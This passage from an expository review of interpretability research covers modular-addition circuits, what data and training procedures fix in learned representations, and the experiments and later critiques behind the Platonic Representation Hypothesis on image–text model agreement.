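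Many accurate networks had no clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met a strict test of circularity, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the numbers sometimes lay along a line or a more complicated curve.

### One algorithm at a more abstract level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile these findings in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They propose that clocks, pizzas and plain networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on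 both lists.

A prime modulus has no factors to provide such lists, but circles can provide looser ones. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the circle with $k = 1$ gives most weight to 0, 1 and 2, while the circle with $k = 2$ gives most weight to 1, 4 and 5. Again, only the correct answer is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in their trained networks grew at about that rate. In plain networks of one to four layers, they also replaced the neurons with simple sums of waves without losing accuracy. Transformers needed additional wave terms in their deeper layers.

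*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that the clock and the pizza are two ways to compute the same map from a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) to a circle. A pair of numbers, each on its own circle, is a point on the torus, and adding them gives a point on a single circle.

McCracken and colleagues would like to extend their account to all groups, but they have not tested most kinds. Researchers also disagree about which algorithm networks learn for shuffles. McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under the same conditions as Chughtai's and found a different algorithm, based on sorting the shuffles into subsets. McCracken and colleagues see these subsets as exact versions of their own approximate lists.

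Whether two of these networks learned "the same" thing depends on the level of description. They agree on the answers and perhaps on the strategy of intersecting lists, but they can differ in how they combine the inputs and often differ in which frequencies they use. A description can be so abstract that agreement is guaranteed. For example, every correct network maps each pair of numbers to its sum, but this reveals nothing about the learners. McCracken and colleagues' proposal is more informative because it could have failed, for instance if the neurons had not followed waves. A claim that learners converge should therefore specify a level of description and what would count as disagreement at that level.

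The theory of natural latents does not supply the level here. Any two of $a$, $b$ and their sum determine the third, so a latent must store all three numbers to meet both of the theory's conditions. The theory does not determine whether a learner arranges those numbers on a circle.

Some researchers have looked for an answer in the task. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that a network that has learned that addition is commutative and associative must arrange the numbers on a circular curve. But the derivation assumes that the numbers lie on a closed loop, so it explains why the loop is circular better than why there is a loop at all. The result also depends partly on the learner. According to *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), earlier work found similar features in networks with different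 nonlinear steps, but a quadratic component, which makes multiplication possible, was essential.

### Why data alone do not fix the hidden variables

These tasks come with correct answers to learn from. Learning from raw observations alone is harder, even with unlimited data. Suppose every scene depends on two independent hidden variables, $u$ and $v$, each following the same bell curve with mean zero. Then $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A learner that uses these mixtures can account for every observation as well as one that uses $u$ and $v$, provided it is flexible enough to undo the mixing. The same argument applies to other continuous variables, because one can stretch them into bell curves, mix them and stretch them back.

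Two learners are therefore guaranteed to recover the same hidden variables only if something rules out the mixtures. This could be an assumption about how the variables produce the observations, or extra information, such as labels or pairs of observations that belong together.

Labels still don't fully determine a network's representation. Many networks compute their outputs as $Wh(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the representation of the input $x$ and $W$ is a final linear layer. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $h$ with $Vh$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ gives the same outputs, so no number of labelled examples can distinguish the two versions. For example, one could double the first entry of every representation and halve the weights that multiply it. A linear probe could detect the same categories in both versions, but an item's nearest neighbours might change.

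### How the training procedure sets distances

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about measuring agreement between image and text models, but it also proves two theorems about what fixes the remaining freedom. Theorem 2 concerns a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix (the encoder) and reconstructs it with another (the decoder).

A single feature illustrates the theorem. Suppose the encoder multiplies the feature by $e$ and the decoder multiplies the result by $w$. Reconstruction is perfect whenever $ew = 1$. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, $e^2 - w^2$ stays constant. If this difference starts at 0, training ends with $e = w = 1$. If it starts at 1.5, training ends with $e^2 = 2$ and $w^2 = 0.5$, so the encoder doubles squared distances along this feature.

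With two features, this can change which items are nearest neighbours. Take three items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.2). A balanced run leaves these positions unchanged, so the first item is closer to the second, at a squared distance of 1, than to the third, at 1.44. Another run might double squared distances along the first feature and halve them along the second. The squared distances then become 2 and 0.72, and the first item is closer to the third.

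This difference comes from the starting weights, so more data cannot remove it, but changing the training procedure can. Weight decay penalizes large weights with a term proportional to $e^2 + w^2$, which is smallest when $e$ and $w$ are equal in size. Forcing the decoder to mirror the encoder also removes the difference.

Shi and colleagues confirmed the main predictions in trained autoencoders. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any sample size agreed on nearest neighbours, distances or CKA within the chosen tolerance. With weight decay, they agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. All the training procedures, however, led to reliable agreement on which directions in the data the autoencoder kept. In this small world, the data therefore determined which directions were represented, while the distances between representations depended on the training procedure.

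The predictions were less accurate for networks that classify small images, which do not meet the theorem's premises. As predicted, weight decay made distances agree in all 96 pairs of runs trained on 250,000 images. But without it, all 96 pairs still agreed on nearest neighbours, although the researchers had predicted unreliable agreement. Starting from small weights had worked for the autoencoder, but it did not reliably make distances agree in these networks when they were trained with momentum, a common way to speed up training.

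### Two objectives that share an order

Theorem 3 concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place items that belong together close to each other and other items further apart. The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of items and a true table of similarities between them. The more similar two items are, the more often they appear as a pair. It also assumes that no item has more or closer potential partners overall than another, and that the learners reach the best possible solution on very large samples.

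Under these premises, a learner that uses InfoNCE, a common contrastive objective, recovers the true similarities. Any two such learners therefore agree on distances as well. A learner with a different objective, the spectral contrastive loss, transforms each true squared distance $D$ into

$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ controls how strongly pairing depends on similarity. With $t = 0.5$, true squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is unchanged, so both learners produce the same lists of nearest neighbours. But the largest distance is now only 2.2 times the smallest instead of four times.

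Even in a simulated world that met the premises, learners needed very large samples to agree exactly on order. Shi and colleagues compared how pairs of learners ordered all the distances among eight items. With about 270 million examples, none of the 96 pairs agreed on the full order, but with about 17 billion, 94 did. Their relative distances still differed at every sample size, as predicted.

Image networks again failed to match the theory. With 500,000 training images, all 64 pairs trained with the two objectives disagreed even on nearest neighbours. The sample may have been too small, but the disagreement also did not take the form the theorem predicts. If the theorem had applied, allowing for any order-preserving transformation would have removed all of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, but it removed only 15%. The theorem shows that different objectives can produce the same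 order with different distances, but it does not explain how these image networks differ.

### Perfect agreement that comes from training

Training can also produce agreement that the data do not require. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem that first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). It covers two networks of stacked linear layers, which may differ in width and depth. Both receive the same inputs, but through different sensors that each apply their own invertible linear transformation, and both learn the same target with some random noise. If both train by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples, every layer of one network ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale, so the CKA between any two of these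 layers is exactly 1.

Almost none of the solutions that fit the data perfectly are aligned in this way. Multiplying the output of any layer by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next layer leaves the predictions the same but usually destroys the alignment. The random batches favour the aligned solutions because they act roughly like a penalty on the size of the gradient. For each layer, this size depends on how large the incoming representation is and how sensitive the error is to the layer's output. Making a representation smaller forces later layers to amplify it, which raises the sensitivity, and only one compromise between the two is best, apart from rotation.

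The differences between sensors disappear because this penalty depends on the size of the representation, whereas weight decay penalises the size of the weights. If one sensor magnifies a feature a hundredfold, the network can represent that feature strongly with small weights, so weight decay favours it. Ziyin and Chuang therefore find that weight decay breaks the alignment, although it restored agreement in Shi and colleagues' autoencoders. The results are compatible because those autoencoders all received their inputs in the same form.

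Changing the target also breaks the alignment, even if the new labels are an invertible linear transformation of the old ones. This supports critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis, who expect categories to depend on goals, though Ziyin and Chuang note that no experiment has yet confirmed the prediction. The theorem about sensors covers only invertible transformations, which lose no information, so it does not apply to a colour camera and a black-and-white one. Real networks are also far from the ideal case, and Ziyin and Chuang cite a CKA of around 0.2 for them.

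The theorem still weakens the inference from the networks' agreement to the structure of the world. Both networks use the same training procedure, which selects one representation from many that predict equally well. Given this shared bias, we would expect them to agree whether or not the category is in the world, so their agreement is no evidence that the representation fits the world's structure better than the others.

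The shared representation does contain information about the world, since it would change if the target rule or the correlations among the inputs changed. Researchers can separate this information from the effects of training by applying robustness analysis to the training procedure. In Shi and colleagues' autoencoders, the directions that the network kept were robust, but the distances between items were not.

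## Images and text: the experiment behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Unlike with addition, nobody knows the true structure that a network ought to find in photographs and sentences. Researchers can still compare a network trained only on pictures with one trained only on text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and started the current debate about convergence. They claim that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

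The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In the hypothesis, the real world $Z$ is outside the cave, and a photograph $X$ and a description $Y$ are two of its shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), "They're both shadows of the same world." A network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same representation of $Z$.

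Other researchers had already suggested that all successful networks represent data alike, an idea they called the "Anna Karenina scenario" after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation reflects the world. This claim needs stronger evidence, since networks trained on the same photographs might agree only because they learned the same quirks of that collection. That explanation is less plausible if one of the networks has never received a photograph.

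### Comparing 78 vision models

The researchers began with vision models alone. They collected 17 vision transformers trained on various objectives, such as naming objects, filling in hidden patches and matching pictures to captions, and 61 convolutional networks. One of the convolutional networks had random weights, and the other 60 had learned contrastively from real or synthetic images.

They measured competence with VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image classification tasks. They trained linear probes for every task and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by competence and measured the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap within each group, using $k = 10$ and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes. The more tasks the models in a group solved, the more they agreed with one another.

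The groups may differ in more than competence, though. For example, 49 of the convolutional networks each learned from a different image collection, which may be why some weak models disagree. People also chose the 19 tasks and their labels, so competence here partly means sorting pictures the way people do.

### Comparing pictures with captions

The main experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and the vision models were transformers trained in five different ways. For each pair of one vision model and one language model, the researchers:

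1. gave the vision model every picture and recorded a vector for it at each layer;
2. gave the language model every caption and averaged the vectors for its words (or parts of words) at each layer;
3. found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture among the other 1,023 pictures, and of each caption among the other captions;
4. calculated the average overlap for every combination of a vision layer and a language layer, and kept the highest score.

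Suppose one of the pictures shows an oak. If three of the ten pictures nearest to it have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption, the picture scores 0.3. The researchers use the pairing of pictures and captions only to calculate the score, not to train the models.

Some of these choices affect the result. Using only the vector for the last part of each caption gave no strong sign of alignment. Keeping the best combination of layers raises the score somewhat even for unrelated models, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds that this choice obscures which layers agree. The dataset is also unusually tidy, with one caption per picture, and according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), this favours alignment.

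The researchers measured language skill by the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of ordinary web text, which is lower for models that predict text better. Language models' agreement with the vision models increased roughly linearly with this skill. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model, tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But these models also differ in size and training data, so the correlation does not show that a more vision-like representation improves mathematics.

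CLIP aligned more closely with the language models than the other vision models did. This is unsurprising, because CLIP learns by matching pictures to captions and so is not really a vision-only model. Training CLIP further (fine-tuning) to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection gave the same network a new objective and new data. This reduced its alignment with the language models, even though ImageNet's labels are human categories.

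The scores reached only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A score of 0.16 means that an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours match, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Later work that calibrates the scores and uses larger collections has weakened the case for convergence.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity between two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That seems reasonable for a study of categories, but it narrows the claim. The evidence is mainly that better models increasingly agree on which items are close. There is much less evidence that they are converging on how all the items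 are arranged relative to one another.

### Why larger and more general models might agree

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks a network must do. A network that only has to tell fire engines from oaks can rely on colour, but it needs more than colour if it must also tell fire engines from ripe tomatoes. Each extra task rules out some representations, so two networks that can do many tasks have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues regard predicting text and filling in hidden image patches as many tasks in one.

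Cao and Yamins (2024), who developed the idea to explain why neural networks resemble brains, call it the contravariance principle. A hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so any two of its solutions are more likely to be similar. The first part is close to a truism if every solution to the hard task also solves the easy one. But those few solutions could still be very different. For instance, requiring a network to get every sum right when adding modulo a prime doesn't favour any frequency over the others.

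In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call the original principle informal and prove a precise version. They measure a task's difficulty by $m$, the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinear effects a network needs to solve the task. Suppose two networks solve the task, and a linear map plus a shift converts one network's representation into the other's at each of two neighbouring layers. Then at least a share $m/d$ of the first network's $d$ units in the earlier layer must match individual units in the second network. If the task needs 60 units, this guarantees a match for 60% of a layer with 100 units, but only 6% of a layer with 1,000.

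Yamins and Nayebi also prove that agreement at the last layer can spread back to all earlier layers. But their strongest conclusions are about minimal networks, which have few spare units, and about networks that process the same inputs. The image and text models in the 2024 experiment receive different inputs, and such large networks are probably not minimal.

The choice of added tasks also matters. People chose the tasks of labelling photographs and predicting text, and people produced the photographs and text. Adding more such tasks favours representations that suit human purposes, and a learner with other purposes might need different ones. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do many things well. They accept that a program that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane, and that a specialised system may work best with shortcuts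 that have little to do with reality.

Their second proposed cause is network size. A larger network can represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Two small networks might settle on different approximations, while two large networks both find the optimum. This argument assumes that there is one best representation and that different objectives share it. But many representations can produce the same outputs, and in Shi and colleagues' theorem, the best solutions for two contrastive objectives have different distances.

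The last proposed cause is a preference for simplicity. Many representations could fit the same data, but Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple ones, especially in larger networks. Weight decay may contribute, but they expect some preference for simplicity without it. This preference is part of the learner's structure, and a representation that is simple for a transformer may not be simple for a brain.

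*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) points out that all three causes explain why agreement might increase, but not why models trained on pictures agree at all with models trained on text. Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument to explain that agreement.

### The argument from co-occurrence

The argument starts with an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each event produces one photograph and one sentence, and no two events produce the same photograph or sentence. This makes the observations bijective, so each one contains all the information about its event.

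A contrastive learner receives pairs of photographs, some from nearby times and some from random times, and learns to tell which are which. The best possible learner gives each pair a dot product equal to its pointwise mutual information (PMI), plus a constant:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the probability that a nearby pair consists of $a$ and $b$, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their overall probabilities. PMI is positive if the two occur together more often than chance would predict and negative if less often. A second learner does the same with sentences. Because photographs and sentences correspond one to one, they have the same table of PMI values. The two learners therefore arrive at the same similarities, apart from a constant, without seeing each other's data, and their CKA would be exactly 1.

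Real captions violate the first premise because they omit details. Suppose oaks and pines each account for 10% of events and squirrels for 5%. Squirrels appear near oaks four times as often as they would by chance, but near pines only as often as they would by chance. Oaks and pines look different in the photographs, but both are captioned "tree".

| Pair | Probability by chance | Actual probability | PMI |
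| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak and squirrel, in photographs | 0.005 | 0.020 | 1.39 |
| Pine and squirrel, in photographs | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| "Tree" and "squirrel", in captions | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.92 |

The image learner places oaks closer to squirrels than pines, but the text learner cannot, however much text it is trained on. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour, that words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information shared by two signals and the capacity of the models limit how far their representations can agree.

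*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested this using pictures with very detailed captions, which a language model summarised at several lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment, as the weaker hypothesis predicts, but they also contained more of what a person had noticed in the picture. The test therefore shows that alignment increases as a text describes a picture more fully. It is weaker evidence that any two rich signals about the world would align.

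The argument also assumes that both learners treat the same events as belonging together. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a similar theorem that relies on this assumption for a family of self-supervised networks. In their idealised setting, networks for different modalities learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs connect the same states of the world. For example, an image network could train on pairs of photographs of the same scene, and a text network on pairs of descriptions of that scene.

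DINOv2 instead learns from pairs of crops from the same photograph, which share a viewpoint and lighting as well as a scene. Language models learn to continue a document, whose parts share a writer's choice of words. Networks may use part of their representation for these shared details, which have no counterpart in the other modality. In one of Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, a text network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) needed 42 times as many samples as one trained on suitable pairs to reach the same alignment with DINOv2. The choice of training pairs, which is learner structure, therefore has a large effect on agreement.

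The mathematics also has a gap, because dot products cannot reproduce every table of PMI values. Huh and colleagues prove that they can reproduce the table if the world is "sufficiently smooth", which requires that different events never occur together more often than chance and that the rates for different pairs are almost equal. The first requirement already excludes the oaks and squirrels above. To meet the second, with 1,000 equally common events that occur together at about half the chance rate, all the rates must be within about 0.7% of one another. A world like this would have almost no categories to discover. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed, but their proof does not cover ordinary cases such as leaves usually appearing near branches.

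### What changing from images to text varied

Changing the input from pixels to words is progress by Schupbach's standard, because it rules out some explanations of the agreement. A language model that has received only text cannot have learned the texture of photographs or the faults of a camera, so these cannot be why it agrees with a vision model.

But text comes from people, not from a second sensor pointed at the world. A person sees a tree and decides whether to mention it and which words to use. That person or another also decides where to point the camera, so human vision and interests influence both the picture and the caption. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and texts contain very similar information by design. He argued that most data are harder to translate, which is why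 people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

Human perception also shapes photographs. Ramidi and Scharp note that ordinary cameras record only the wavelengths people can see, usually from about eye level, and that image compression discards details people rarely notice. They argue that images and text agree because both reflect how people experience the world. In their example, pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, and the word "dragon" has similar neighbours in text, even though dragons don't exist.

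Huh and colleagues' own study of colour illustrates the same problem. They measured how often pairs of colours occur close together in small photographs and used the results to arrange the colours in three dimensions. They also arranged 20 colour words by how two language models represent them. All the arrangements roughly matched a standard colour space designed to reflect human colour perception. The physical world probably contributes to the match, because neighbouring points on an object often reflect similar light. But the similarity of two colours also depends on the receptors in the eye, so images and text can agree on something that is partly specific to humans.

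The models also have shared origins. All those in the comparison of pictures and captions were transformers trained by gradient methods. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. Both pressures could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

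Ramidi and Scharp suggest generating images, sounds and descriptions from a simulated world with a known structure, and checking whether separately trained models recover that structure. This would show whether agreement between models reflects the true structure, though only in a world that a person designed. Another option would be to compare models trained on photographs from cameras that nobody aims with models trained on radar or ground vibrations recorded at the same places. If these models still grouped trees together, human descriptions could not be the reason.

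## How much of the agreement between images and text survives re-measurement

In the 2024 experiment, image and text networks shared at most about 16% of their nearest neighbours on a set of 1,024 captioned pictures. In 2026, several research groups asked how much of this agreement depends on the size of the networks, the number of pictures and the choice of measure. They used largely the same public networks, so they disagree more about what the measurements mean than about the networks.

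### Agreement by chance in wide and deep networks

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to their width and depth.

Width is the number of entries $d$ in a representation. Suppose two networks encode $n$ pictures as random vectors. When $d$ is small, some pictures are close together and others far apart, but when $d$ is very large, all the pictures are nearly the same distance apart. Both networks then have nearly the same table of similarities, so their CKA is close to 1 although neither has learned anything. When $d$ is well below $n$, the CKA expected by chance is roughly $d/n$. In the 2024 experiment, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8.

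Real networks use some dimensions much more than others, which lowers the chance level of CKA. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for this level, the average CKA after the captions are randomly shuffled. If both representations vary equally in $r$ directions and not at all in the rest, the average is $r/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of pictures. With 1,024 pictures, that is about 0.10 for 100 directions and 0.49 for 500. The chance level of neighbour overlap, with $k$ neighbours per picture, is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the networks' width.

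Network depth can inflate measured agreement because researchers usually keep the highest score among all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test, which they call null calibration:

1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
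2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled pairs and record the highest score.
4. Do this a few hundred times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
5. Rescale the original score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

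For example, suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.45. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the 2024 experiment. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures that depend on the whole layout of the items also lost most of their trend, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on the distances between nearby items showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. This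 is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but networks with the same neighbours can have different distances.

The result leaves Huh and colleagues' main evidence intact because they relied on neighbour overlap, but it mostly removes the reason to extend their conclusion to the whole layout of the representations.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation of why networks would agree more easily on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them. In its model, each object has a few attributes from a long list, and a network represents the object by adding up one direction per attribute. Good networks agree on which attributes an object has but give them different weights. Objects with many attributes in common are therefore close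 together in every good network, but the exact distances vary from one network to another.

They also suggest that width may increase genuine agreement as well as chance agreement. A wider network has more room to keep its attribute directions nearly perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less. The directions they extracted from 30 models became closer to perpendicular as width increased. Calibration is still necessary, because shuffling measures chance agreement on the real representations and not on random vectors.

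### A case with the same neighbours and different distances

Suppose two learners encode three trees (oak, pine, birch) and three vehicles (car, van, bus). Both place any two members of the same group at a distance of 1. Learner A places every tree at a distance of 3 from every vehicle, while Learner B places them only 1.1 apart.

With $k = 2$, each tree's nearest neighbours are the other two trees in both learners, and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles. The learners' neighbour overlap is therefore 1, against a chance level of 0.4. Their CKA is only 0.69, and shuffling the items would give 0.50 on average.

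The difference matters for categories. Trees form an obvious group for learner A, but for learner B an oak is almost as different from a pine as from a bus, and a little noise would hide the group. A linear probe could find "tree" in both learners, and identical lists of neighbours would not show that the category stands out only for learner A.

Actual image and text networks, however, also disagree about which items are closer together, beyond any stretching of a shared order. Shi and colleagues first fitted a straight line from one network's squared distances to the other's, and then allowed any curve that preserves the order of the distances. In 136 pairs of networks, the curve explained a median of only 0.04% more of the mismatch than the line at one depth and 0.12% more at another.

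### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

A set of 1,024 pictures contains few close matches for any one picture. If it includes only a handful of cars, a vision model and a language model may both match one car to the same second car because nothing else is close. Koepke and colleagues argue that such agreement is weak evidence of how the models organise cars. In a much larger set, the two models may make different but reasonable choices, with the vision model choosing a car in the same pose and the language model choosing a caption that names the same model of car in any pose.

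To test this, they kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection the models searched for neighbours, first to a million pairs from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the web. Overlap between DINOv2's neighbours and those of a language model with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k = 10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k = 1$.

Agreement between models of the same modality was much more stable. Two language models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of items at every collection size, and two versions of DINOv2 agreed for 35% to 45%. Overlap for same-modality pairs fell by at most a factor of two, while overlap between images and text fell by a factor of about 50. The size of the collection alone therefore does not explain the drop between images and text.

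Koepke and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. Agreement still dropped when they chose the best layers again at each collection size and when they used other models. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew. Agreement between text and video, and between text and audio, also fell as collections grew to as many as 100,000 items.

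An overlap of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times the chance level for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of around 1% indicates partial agreement, not convergence. This seems a valid objection to the claim that networks are approaching one representation, but it is less damaging to the claim that they share some structure.

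Agreement stayed about the same when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of its size. In a collection of a million items, 1% is 10,000 neighbours, so this comparison is closer to testing whether two models agree on a broad category than whether they agree on the most similar item. The 2024 experiment measured agreement at the same coarse level, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues make the same point against the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the "local" neighbourhoods that survived calibration were also about 1% of the set. Agreement on the Wikipedia pairs was stable but not high, as most members of these coarse neighbourhoods still differed between images and text.

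Another experiment dropped the assumption that each image has exactly one caption. It used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image, and another with 12 generated images for each text prompt. As the researchers added more images per prompt, an image's nearest neighbours became other images for the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbours had to be other prompts. Overlap fell even when any image for the right prompt counted as a match. But a measure that compared all items within a fixed radius, and treated the several versions of an item as one, remained stable. Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to a flaw in the usual measure, which counts a difference in how densely the two modalities fill their spaces as disagreement.

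### Whether stronger language models still agree more with vision

The Platonic hypothesis got its force from the prediction that agreement would keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and checked whether it predicted the agreement of newer models with DINOv2.

The line did not predict the newer models' agreement with vision from their scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its $R^2$ was between −1.75 and −0.58, where 1 means perfect predictions and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the newer models' average. The newer models were better at the tests, but their agreement with vision had levelled off. The line predicted somewhat better from two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, with an $R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49, although recent models score so well on these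 measures that they are hard to tell apart.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes much of the weakening to poor captions. It compares 21 language models, including recent ones, by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation between these scores and the models' agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful human descriptions from the DOCCI dataset. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so cleaner captions seem to matter more than longer ones. Scores on a school mathematics test had no significant correlation with agreement, which suggests that the trend reflects knowledge of the visible world rather than general ability.

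Both findings could be correct. A correlation across weak and strong models can remain high even if agreement levels off among the strongest, and Koepke and colleagues tested whether the earlier trend continues among the strongest. The DOCCI comparison also used ten neighbours from 1,024 pairs, or about 1%, so it measures coarse agreement. On a million Wikipedia pairs, Koepke and colleagues found that the trend disappeared with ten neighbours but returned when they used 1% of the collection as neighbours.

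Agreement also depends on more than a model's ability. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, a text network with only 33 million parameters learned from the texts that accompany 50 million web images, using a self-supervised objective that matches related texts. It scored 0.125 on the 2024 benchmark, level with general language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The same kind of network scored only 0.034 when it learned from a collection of Flickr photo captions. The small network is presumably much worse than the large models at most language tasks, yet it agrees with vision equally well. High agreement is therefore not good evidence that a model has learned more about the world, because the objective and the choice of text can also produce it.

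### Shared categories and a different order within them

Koepke and colleagues examined what the image and text models share, if not their nearest neighbours, using category-labelled photographs from ImageNet and detailed machine-written captions. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and computes the correlation between the two rankings. RSA gives every pair equal weight, while CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the items vary most.

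The agreement between two vision models serves as a realistic ceiling for each score. Agreement between image and text models reached 83% to 92% of that ceiling on CKA but only 51% to 58% on RSA. Longer captions increased this agreement up to about 100 to 250 words but added little beyond that. Two language models agreed closely with each other at every caption length. Missing detail in the text therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

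The researchers then rebuilt each representation from only its strongest directions of variation. Agreement between images and text peaked at an RSA of 0.75 with three directions and dropped to 0.55 when they restored the rest. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models lost at most 0.02 in the same test, so the additional directions were not noise. When the researchers averaged all the pictures in each category, restoring the extra directions reduced agreement much less. Vision and language models therefore seem to share a broad arrangement of categories but arrange the pictures within them differently.

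Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as each kind of animal perceives it. A tick senses differences in temperature and a bat senses echoes, so their perceptual worlds may overlap only in part.

The contrast between shared categories and private details is less sharp than this suggests. Within a single category, image and text models reached 77% to 85% of the vision ceiling on RSA. For the arrangement of the categories themselves, they scored 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 scored by the weakest pair of vision models. By this measure, they agree about as well inside categories as between them. The low figure of 51% to 58% comes from ranking all pairs together, which also requires the models to agree on how differences inside one category compare with differences between categories.

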